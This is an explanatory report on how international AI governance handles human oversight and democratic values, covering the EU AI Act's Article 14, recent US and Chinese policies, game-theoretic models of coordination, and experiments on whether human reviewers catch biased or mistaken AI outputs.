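# Human oversight and democratic values in the international coordination of AI governance

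## Human oversight, democratic values and the national approaches to AI

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards, agreements and institutions through which people steer how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national. Governments have tried to make their national arrangements compatible, or at least keep them from conflicting, through treaties, trade rules, United Nations meetings, groups of allies and talks between rivals. Two principles recur in these efforts at international coordination. Human oversight means arrangements by which people can understand, correct, override or stop an AI system. Democratic values are accountable government, free elections, civil and political rights, the rule of law, and a say for the public in making rules.

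International coordination matters because AI products can be built in one country and used in another. For example, a company in California trains a model, a software firm in Dublin uses it to build a program that sorts job applications, and an employer in São Paulo uses the program to reject a candidate. Each place has its own rules. If the candidate wants to know why she was rejected, she may find that nobody under the jurisdiction of her own courts can explain the model, let alone change it.

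A government can also cut off access to AI for people abroad who have no vote in the matter. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive goods, to Fable and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York, described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the general public lost access too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported disruption for customers everywhere. The models came back on July 1, but foreign businesses that had built on Fable had no part in either decision.

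### What "human oversight" can mean

The term "human oversight" covers several powers, usually held by different people. One is review of a single decision, as when a bank's program recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer reads the file and can overturn the recommendation. Another is power over a whole system, as when the bank's engineers discover that the program marks down applicants from certain districts and retrain it or switch it off. The loan officer normally lacks that power, and the engineers may never look at an individual file. A third is public authority over AI development, where a legislature or agency decides which models companies may train or release and on what terms. It might, for instance, require a laboratory to admit government testers before a launch.

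A country can have a lot of one kind of human oversight and very little of another. A state that approves every powerful model before release may still give people who are refused a loan nobody to appeal to, while one that guarantees them a human reviewer may have no way to stop a dangerous model. So when governments jointly endorse "human oversight", the phrase alone does not specify what they have agreed to do.

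### What "democratic values" can mean

The phrase "democratic values" sometimes describes the content of rules. The European Union's ban on social scoring, the practice of rating people by their conduct or character, is democratic in this sense because it protects individual rights, including against an elected government.

Sometimes "democratic" describes procedure, meaning who makes the rules and who answers for them. The EU's AI Act is an example. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The member states' ministers settled their position in December 2022, and their negotiators reached a deal with those of the elected Parliament a year later, after three days of talks. The ministers formally adopted the law in May 2024. The procedure behind a law doesn't determine its content, since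 a freely elected parliament can vote for mass surveillance and a government can protect privacy by decree.

"Democratic" is often just a name for a group of countries, roughly the United States and its partners as opposed to China and Russia. Actual memberships fit that label badly. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the countries that joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, in June 2026. They included Germany and the Netherlands but also Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy. A month later Brazil, which is a democracy, signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization alongside Russia, Belarus and Cuba, as DW reported.

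### Oversight without democracy

A government can accept human oversight of AI without addressing democratic values, as China's president did in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He did not mention elections, human rights or a public voice in rule-making. On values, he spoke of "humanity's common values" and of protecting the diversity of civilisations.

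That omission fits a considered Chinese position. China's internet regulator devoted part of a July 2026 initiative on AI agents to "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai conference. On this view, countries can govern AI together without agreeing on politics, and a democracy clause would make one group's institutions a requirement for taking part. Costigan doubted that Beijing would apply the principle evenly. Her test was Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models. In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control as well as control of a machine.

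American texts of the same summer have a similar gap. A presidential memorandum of June 5 on national security requires AI systems that are "steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, has no provision for public participation or for the rights of people whom AI affects. An American official could fairly argue that it needs none, because Congress, the courts and a free press act as checks on any order, though how well they have checked this one is disputed.

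### The national approaches in late 2026

**The European Union** regulates AI through the AI Act, a binding law whose requirements increase with risk and apply mainly to uses of AI. The European Commission lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are those whose errors can seriously harm safety or rights, such as systems used in hiring, credit, policing, asylum and the courts. Companies that supply them must assess the risks, check the data, keep logs and build in human oversight. Disclosure rules apply to chatbots and synthetic images. The Act sets no rules for other systems, which the Commission says are the vast majority of AI systems in the EU. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate those models, order corrections and impose fines.

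Europe's rules are less binding in practice than the label "binding law" suggests. The EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and later, after companies complained that the rules would hold them back against American and Chinese rivals. eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, compares this delay with the American and Chinese approaches. The postponed duties include human oversight, so the part of the Act that would most help a rejected borrower or job applicant does not yet bind anyone. For general-purpose models, much of the practical guidance is in a voluntary code of practice.

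**The United States** has no general federal AI law. Its main federal instrument for the most capable models is Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, and Trump's stated reason for a light touch is a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and cyber defence, then decides which of them count as "covered frontier models", a frontier model being one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers may, if they wish,

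- ask the government whether a model in development is covered,
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and
- work with the government to choose the partners who get it early.

The 30 days therefore end with the first release to selected outsiders, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public launch may come later. Under a closing clause, none of this may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

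The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models could prove narrow, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. Tanner and colleagues added that the order gives no purpose for the 30-day window beyond identifying covered models. They also noted that it reduces the federal standards institute to a consultative role, although the institute's AI centre already tests models under agreements with the main laboratories. As a form of human oversight, the order gives public authorities weak control over AI development, addresses only one kind of danger, and does not cover individual decisions.

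Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners and explained that the government had asked it to. The wider launch followed official approval in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these steps together as de facto licensing. The Center, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress never authorised such a system and that the public cannot read the rules. Just Security, a legal journal, had pointed out that a president could not lawfully have imposed compulsory licensing without backing in statute, so the order's disclaimer concedes less than it appears to.

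There is clearer evidence of secrecy than of coercion. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its framework in August and did not publish it. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework. There is a decent argument for classifying the cyber tests, since attackers could learn from them, but it does not apply to the basic procedure or to which companies and models the framework covers.

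Other governments have their own reasons to want to see the framework's text. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) observed that it therefore does little about leading Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. In October, Conner was still asking in a second article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that wants to test an American model before its own hospitals or banks use it cannot plan to do so without knowing what the framework allows.

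Much of the binding AI law in America comes from the states. California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), which covered a December 2025 presidential order against such laws. Six months later states were regulating more, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported, and Congress has repeatedly refused to override them. The newest federal addition is an accord of September 29, 2026, in which the heads of major AI companies promised independent audits and oversight by their boards. It carries no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how the executive branch has handled AI, so who answers for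 these rules may be discussed more publicly in 2027.

**China** has binding rules on particular uses of AI. Agence France-Presse describes regulations on AI companions, in force since July 2026, that aim to curb emotional dependency and ban digital clones of real people without their consent. Providers are also subject to registration, security reviews and content controls, according to Callegari and Alaamer's *Diverging paths to AI governance* for the World Economic Forum. The state censors AI output much as it censors the rest of the internet. The officials who oversee AI also limit what citizens can read and say about those officials.

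China talks about human control of AI, but Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina collection, called its requirements for the underlying models "modest". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, however, expected stricter testing before release to follow Xi's speech. A general slowdown is outside the mainstream of Chinese policy, according to analysts at the Oxford China Policy Lab quoted by Agence France-Presse, partly because some in China feel that American export controls have already held the country back for years.

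Abroad, China supports a central role for the United Nations and offers developing countries training and technology. Xi promised 5,000 places on courses over five years. China has also set up its own organisation in Shanghai, with 29 founding signatories. Xi presented it as a response to the Global South's call, while Schaefer saw it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led groups and a way to spread Chinese technology. Both can be true, and a government without a frontier laboratory may care more about getting training and technology than about China's motives for providing them.

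**Other countries** mix these methods. Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, which consists of guiding principles, a code of conduct and a framework for voluntary reporting. These are soft law, meaning written commitments that are not legally binding. Callegari and Alaamer see the process as a way to connect different national systems, and they count more than 50 countries and regions in its group of supporters. However, the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts at the Évian summit in June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues noted, which is a poor sign for a scheme that depends on political attention.

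The United Kingdom has its existing regulators apply general principles, such as fairness and accountability, in their own fields. Singapore combines voluntary frameworks with sector-specific rules, according to the summary accompanying *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI. India's guidelines of November 2025 also include human oversight among their principles, but rely on existing law and voluntary measures. South Korea and India could therefore agree to the same international statement on oversight, but only South Korea would have a dedicated AI law to enforce it.

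### Ways of fitting different rules together

At Évian, the G7 leaders called for a "harmonized, interoperable" framework to protect children online, but harmonization and interoperability are different goals.

Suppose one country requires a helmet to survive a drop from one and a half metres, while its neighbour requires two metres and a chin strap test. Harmonisation means making the rules the same, so the two governments would agree on one drop height and one strap test. Interoperability means keeping the rules different but arranging them so that work done for one counts towards the other. The laboratories might measure impact in the same way and record it on the same form, so that a maker who has passed at two metres can reuse the result in the first country, and one who has passed at one and a half metres need only add the two-metre drop and the strap test. Mutual recognition means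 each country accepts the other's tests, certificates or rules as good enough for its own market, so a helmet approved in one can be sold in the other without further testing.

To harmonise their AI rules, countries would have to agree on what human oversight requires of, for example, a hiring program. Interoperability requires less agreement, since a company could use the risk assessment it prepares for European regulators as part of its voluntary report under the Hiroshima process. Mutual recognition depends most on trust, because a government that accepts a foreign certificate relies on a regulator its own voters cannot remove. That government would at least want to read the regulator's rules, which the American framework for frontier models does not yet allow.

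## Shared standards or several approaches: the case for each

Shared AI rules take years to negotiate, and afterwards no government can easily change them alone. Countries therefore have to decide which rules are worth sharing despite this. That depends largely on whether the harm a rule is meant to prevent crosses borders, and whether a government could gain by quietly breaking the rule.

### The case for shared standards

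AI can do damage far from the country that regulates it. If a lightly regulated laboratory releases a model that helps criminals write malware, they could use it to attack hospitals in any country. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives such spillovers as one reason why international organisations took up AI. It cites a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 AI governance initiatives launched by international organisations from 2015 to 2021, and 154 by national authorities.

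The argument is strong for malware and weapons, but a lot of AI harm stays within one country, as it did in two of the worst failures that Tallberg and colleagues mention. Australia had to cancel 400,000 welfare debts that its "Robodebt" scheme had wrongly issued. In the Netherlands, wrongful algorithm-generated demands to repay child benefits pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and the government resigned over it. An international rule might have helped those families, but the case for it would have to rest on their rights, since no other country suffered.

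Another worry is that a government that relaxes its rules may attract developers, leading its neighbours to relax theirs too. Tallberg and colleagues conclude that a level playing field could therefore be in everyone's interest, though they argue this from theory and do not measure it. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties fits the theory, but South Korea, China and several American states tightened their AI rules in the same year, so governments do not always yield to competitive pressure.

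Different rules also cost companies money. Suppose ten countries each require their own assessment of a hiring program, and each assessment costs €100,000. A firm selling in all ten would pay €1 million, which is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with a turnover of €1 billion and 20% for a start-up with €5 million. Identical rules would reduce the cost to €100,000. If the countries kept their own rules but let firms reuse four-fifths of the first assessment in each of the others, the cost would be €280,000. Firms would therefore get most of the saving from interoperability alone. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, oppose a single world regulator but want countries to identify and reduce AI risks in compatible ways, partly to help companies build for a global market.

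Companies can also exploit gaps between rules, for example by training a model where nobody inspects training and selling it elsewhere. A jurisdiction with a big market, such as the EU, can close part of the gap alone by applying its rules to everything sold there. Such rules don't cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally, and they do little for a small country that a company could leave. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, expect a lack of consensus to benefit mainly the countries that produce AI and to harm marginalised people in the countries that buy it.

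### The case for several approaches

People in different places may want different things from the same system. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of healthcare, where cultures can weigh trade-offs very differently and regional standards may be necessary. Gwagwa and Mollema worry about "cultural imposition", in which poorer countries receive rules and systems that contain foreign assumptions. They quote African scholars who fear that gendered chatbots could create new expectations of women, much as colonial rule eroded indigenous women's rights.

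Differences in values are easy to overstate, though. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that China's public security ministry banned 100 apps in 2019 for failing to meet privacy standards, although Western writers often assume that China cares little about data privacy. It is also usually the government that speaks for a country's values, and when a government defends the censorship of chatbots as local culture, its citizens may have had no chance to disagree.

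Variety lets countries learn from each other. Kerry and colleagues describe overlapping efforts as natural experiments, some of which will fail. Variety is attractive for human oversight of individual decisions, because countries could try different ways of reviewing and appealing them. But to compare the results, they would have to publish what they do and count complaints and overturned decisions in similar ways, and counting in similar ways is itself a shared standard.

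Separate rules also limit the damage from a single mistake, at least for some kinds of harm. Suppose ten countries each write their own safeguards, and each set has an independent 5% chance of failing. If a failure harms only the country where it happens, the average number of countries harmed is 0.5, the same as under one shared set with a 5% chance of failing. But separate safeguards will almost never all fail together, and the countries whose safeguards hold can show the others what works.

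The result is very different if one failure is enough to hurt everyone, as with the release of a very dangerous model. The chance that all ten sets of safeguards hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance of disaster is about 40%. With one shared set, the chance of disaster would be 5%. This assumes that the shared safeguards are as good as the national ones, and a compromise between ten governments might well be worse.

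Finally, shared rules face a serious objection about self-government, because voters can throw out a parliament that passed a bad AI law but cannot easily amend a treaty with fifty parties. Yet small countries may not govern themselves without shared rules either, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. Gwagwa and Mollema think an international framework would let smaller countries pool their interests and bargain with great powers and corporations. They also want to keep a diversity of jurisdictions, so that nobody can capture all regulation by capturing one body.

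### Three games between two countries

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps separate problems that need different kinds of agreement. The examples below use two imaginary countries, Arden and Belmar. In each pair of numbers, Arden's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

Suppose Arden and Belmar want a common form for companies to report how they trained and tested an AI system. Arden's companies already use form A and Belmar's use form B. If both countries adopt A, Arden gets a payoff of 3 and Belmar gets 2. If both adopt B, Arden gets 2 and Belmar gets 3. If they use different forms, each gets 1. Once both have adopted A, Belmar would drop from 2 to 1 if it went back to B alone, so it stays, and nobody needs to check that it complies. Stein (1982) called such arrangements "self-enforcing" in *Coordination and collaboration*. Belmar might walk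 out publicly to try to force a change to B, but it would gain nothing by cheating in secret.

The dispute is over whose version of a standard to use. Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, compares it to two cars that reach a crossing at the same time. Letting Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would prevent a collision, as would letting the car on the right go first, but the Cadillac rule always favours the same driver. In a 1991 study of broadcasting, satellites and telephones, Krasner found that countries mostly argued over which of several workable arrangements to choose, and that their relative power explained the results. Where no country could settle the matter alone, countries built joint rules.

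Governments that join AI standards work late could be at a disadvantage, as latecomers to radio were. International meetings reserved radio bands for particular uses, and countries could then claim free frequencies within them. That suited the countries that already had transmitters. Stein recounts that developing countries demanded planned allocation as the bands filled up.

In the game, both countries prefer any shared standard to none. That is plausible for a reporting form but less so for rules on what a chatbot may say about religion. If each country got 2.5 from keeping its own rule, neither would accept the other's for 2, and leaving the rules different would be reasonable. Interoperability raises the payoff from keeping separate standards, because two forms create less extra work if companies can reuse work across forms A and B.

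Other problems are about how strict to be. The table shows two versions.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Arden lax, Belmar strict | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Arden strict, Belmar lax | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both lax | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma fits pre-release testing of commercial models if testing delays a launch and the first company to launch takes the customers. Arden does one point better by being lax, whatever Belmar does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Belmar is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if Belmar is lax. Belmar reasons the same way, so both are lax and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

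A promise to be strict does not solve this, because each country gains by breaking it. The parties have to define cheating and be able to detect it. According to Stein, this is why arms control treaties and the International Coffee Agreement had elaborate provisions for monitoring. Repeated dealings can help. Suppose Arden breaks the agreement and Belmar responds by being lax from then on. Arden gains one point in the first year and loses one in every later year. But if Belmar takes five years to notice, Arden has five years of gains before the losses begin. Stein doubted that repetition would be enough between states, because they cannot assume their dealings will continue forever and the stakes are often too high to risk being exploited.

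In the assurance game, a government that is lax while its partner is strict gets 3, less than the 4 it gets when both are strict. The choice of whether to let military AI systems respond to an attack without human approval may be an example. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues warn that automation could escalate a conflict faster than people can exercise judgement. If both governments fear that enough, each will keep a person in charge provided the other does too. The worst outcome for either is to require human approval when the other does not.

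How confident must Arden be? Let p be the probability, in its estimate, that Belmar will be strict. Arden's average payoffs are then:

- Strict: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- Lax: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Being strict is at least as good as being lax when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3. If Arden is 60% confident that Belmar will be strict, it would average 2.4 by being strict and 2.6 by being lax. It would therefore be lax, even though both want the same outcome and Arden thinks Belmar will probably be strict.

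Countries can get over this threshold by reassuring each other, for example by inviting foreign officers to watch exercises. They can also lower it by making it less harmful to be let down. If the payoff from being strict alone were 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one half. Stein thought that solving this kind of problem takes little more than information about what the other side wants. He cited extradition treaties, which assure each country that the other will hand over fugitives too.

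It is hard to know which game two real governments are playing. If a faster military system gives a decisive advantage, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The US and Chinese governments have both called for AI that people can control, but these statements do not settle the question, because a government that planned to race ahead would have good reason to say the same.

Governments may also care less about their own payoff than about their lead over a rival. In both strictness games, two countries that make the same choice are level, and a lax country is three points ahead of a strict one. Being lax is then always the better choice, and neither country gains anything from an agreement. This is a real danger between the United States and China, which both want to lead in AI, as Kerry and colleagues note. Stein observed that among many countries this cannot be true of every pair,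 so some will still have something to agree on.

### Many centres of authority

Countries deal with the problems of AI governance in many forums at once. In polycentric governance, many centres of authority overlap and none ranks above the others. The idea is closely associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water without relying on a central authority.

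Kerry and colleagues favour something similar for AI, a "network of networks" in which some bodies can carry on if others fail. They reject an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a proposal that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have supported. They expect a single body to be too slow and to know too little, and they point to the internet, where a loose collection of organisations sets the technical standards. They accept that the internet also spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security and privacy later.

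Everyone has a reason to follow internet protocols, because a computer that ignores them cannot connect. The internet is therefore weak evidence about whether loose networks can stop a country from secretly skipping safety tests.

Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, give a less favorable picture of overlapping institutions. They studied rights over seeds and plant genes, which fall under a "regime complex", their term for a set of partly overlapping institutions with no agreed ranking. Tallberg and colleagues apply the term to AI. In 1983, developing countries used the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which they dominated, to declare plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred trade negotiations, where it could offer access to its market, and won stronger intellectual property rules there. Developing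 countries also got language into the 1992 biodiversity convention that partly undercut those trade rules.

Governments created some of these conflicts deliberately, writing rules in one forum that contradicted another's to force a new negotiation. An AI company or government that dislikes one body's rules could likewise take its case to another, and those with money, staff and bargaining power are best placed to do so.

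Still, the overlapping institutions eventually settled one of their worst conflicts. International gene banks had given open access to seeds, while the biodiversity convention recognised national control over them. After about a decade of trying things out, governments agreed on a treaty that pools 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Companies that sell products based on the pool pay part of their profits into a conservation fund. A decade is a very long time in AI, though it may be acceptable for seeds.

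### Agreeing on a practice but not on the reasons

Governments with very different politics may still agree on what to do. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, two people can vote for the same speed limit even if one wants to minimise deaths and the other thinks that drivers have no right to endanger pedestrians. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes turn to particulars when they cannot agree on a principle.

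People can also agree on a principle and disagree on the particulars. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, noted that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" helps people write constitutions together. But it leaves a lot undecided. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary, quotes his example that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. A joint statement in favour of "human oversight" is a similarly abstract agreement.

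A narrower agreement could cover only practice, for instance by requiring that an operator be able to disconnect any AI system that runs a power grid. A European government might support this to protect people's safety, and a Chinese government might support it to protect social order.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect shared practical rules to do more for cooperation between East Asia and the West than a search for shared fundamental values. Human rights are their best example. Western philosophy and Buddhism differ greatly on the individual's place in the cosmos, but people can justify the same rights from either. Their example of the treaty banning nuclear weapons is less encouraging, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

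Critics object that such norms have too little content to matter, or are too fragile to last. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more durable if several moral traditions support it, provided that each has substantial reasons for doing so and no culture has forced its values on the others. This is close to what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

That is a good answer to the charge of fragility, but it does not address disputes over what the rule means. When a case comes up that negotiators did not foresee, people interpret the rule according to their reasons for accepting it. Suppose countries agree that officials must be able to shut down any AI system that threatens public safety, and a chatbot starts telling people, accurately, where a protest will take place. A government that signed the agreement to protect social order may shut the chatbot down,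 while one that signed it to protect people from injury would see no reason to. Both could claim to be following the agreement, and the officials enforcing it would face the argument about democratic values that negotiators had avoided.

Raustiala and Victor found that public deadlines pushed governments negotiating over plant genes to adopt broad language that hid their differences. The governments had to deal with those differences later. Sometimes waiting helped. A 1989 text tried to reconcile different readings of "common heritage", but within two years governments had moved towards national ownership and the question no longer mattered.

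Vague wording does little harm where nobody gains by breaking the rule, as with a common reporting form, but in a prisoner's dilemma it lets a country be lax and claim it read the text differently. Governments could have different reasons for agreeing to test frontier models, but they would still have to write down what counts as a test, who sees the results and how long a developer must wait before release.

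## What human oversight requires and how well it works

Of the laws described so far, the EU's AI Act sets out in the most detail what a human overseer must be able to do. These requirements are in Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems and which nobody has to comply with before December 2027. The article covers oversight of single decisions and of whole systems in use, while other parts of the Act deal with public control over AI development. Researchers have been testing whether people can do what the article requires, and have found that they often can't, at least under their usual working conditions.

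### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which makes a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a software firm sells a bank a program that scores loan applications, the firm is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the loan officer who reads the scores is the overseer. The firm must design the program so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026. The oversight measures must fit the program's risks, autonomy and context. The firm can build them into the program, specify measures for the bank to carry out, or do both.

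The loan officer must be able to understand what the program can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. She would need to know, for instance, that it learned mostly from salaried borrowers and does badly with the self-employed. She would also need to notice if it suddenly began to refuse everyone from one district. She can't see that by reviewing one file at a time, so someone has to give her figures on the program's decisions as a whole.

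The loan officer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean that 70% of similar borrowers repaid their loans, or that the applicant ranks above 70% of other applicants. An officer who confuses the two will make bad decisions even if she is careful.

The overseer must be able to decide against using the program in any particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it, using a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. Stopping a loan program is easy because applications can wait in a queue. But abruptly stopping a system that balances a power grid could cause a blackout, so the provider has to work out in advance how to stop it safely.

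The provider's remaining duty is to supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement is modest, because an overseer can know about automation bias and still give in to it, and the article does not require anyone to measure whether she does. All of these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

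Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a railway station's cameras against a watch list, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If each verifier wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 1% of false matches get past both. But verifiers who see the same blurry image beside the same high match score will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could then be close to 10%.

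The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained. The rule does not apply in these fields if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank, as the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the program, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. If it has reason to think that the program presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

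But the bank remains free to organise its own staff and resources. Neither article limits how many files an officer handles in a day, or sets a minimum time per file or a minimum share of errors she must catch. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, likewise complain that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. National guidance may fill part of the gap. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

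### Experiments on human overseers

Much of the current debate goes back to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, in which Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that the evidence did not support their main assumption, that people can oversee algorithms. He also argued that the policies could do harm by giving a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors escape accountability for bad systems. Green compared the policies with existing research on how people use algorithms but did not measure how each policy worked in practice, so his survey is stronger evidence that the assumption is common than that all 41 policies failed.

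In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes it. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

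Of these professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic, discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, their preference for women disappeared, but their preference for Germans did not shrink. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight did not cancel out the system's bias, even though the overseers knew about it.

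Yet these people often overrode the system. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People overrode the system partly to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

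Adding up numbers is not much like a real job, and a real recruiter might worry about a discrimination claim, so the exact figures may not apply in an office. Still, the experiment shows how a system can shift many people's decisions slightly in the same direction even if none of them trusts it much.

Automation bias is easier to see in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Hospitals would not want a system that is wrong 30% of the time,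 but rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because readers would have less reason to look for them.

Article 14 relies partly on tools for interpreting outputs and on awareness of automation bias, and there is some evidence on both. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

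Warning people about an AI's errors works somewhat better. Vicente and Matute had people classify invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. In their first experiment, with 175 students, people who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than people who were told that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements are equivalent. But in a later experiment with 243 participants, those with AI support made more errors than those who worked alone, even though the warning gave some protection. The AI could add little besides errors because people could do this task well unaided.

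Human judgement and AI have worked well together elsewhere. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two doctors assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted ones and 13.1% of the assisted ones. The doctors also caught some of AMIE's false findings. When it reported a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the patient's scans, a cardiologist questioned it and it withdrew the finding. The trial did not test AMIE alone, so it is unknown how much the doctors improved the AI's work.

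Another encouraging result comes from court work. Courts can issue a default judgment against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, often over a debt, so there may be nobody to point out mistakes in the creditor's papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people checking such cases with and without an AI assistant that cited the documents. With the assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed. Checking a cited page is much easier than deciding whether to trust a score that comes with no evidence.

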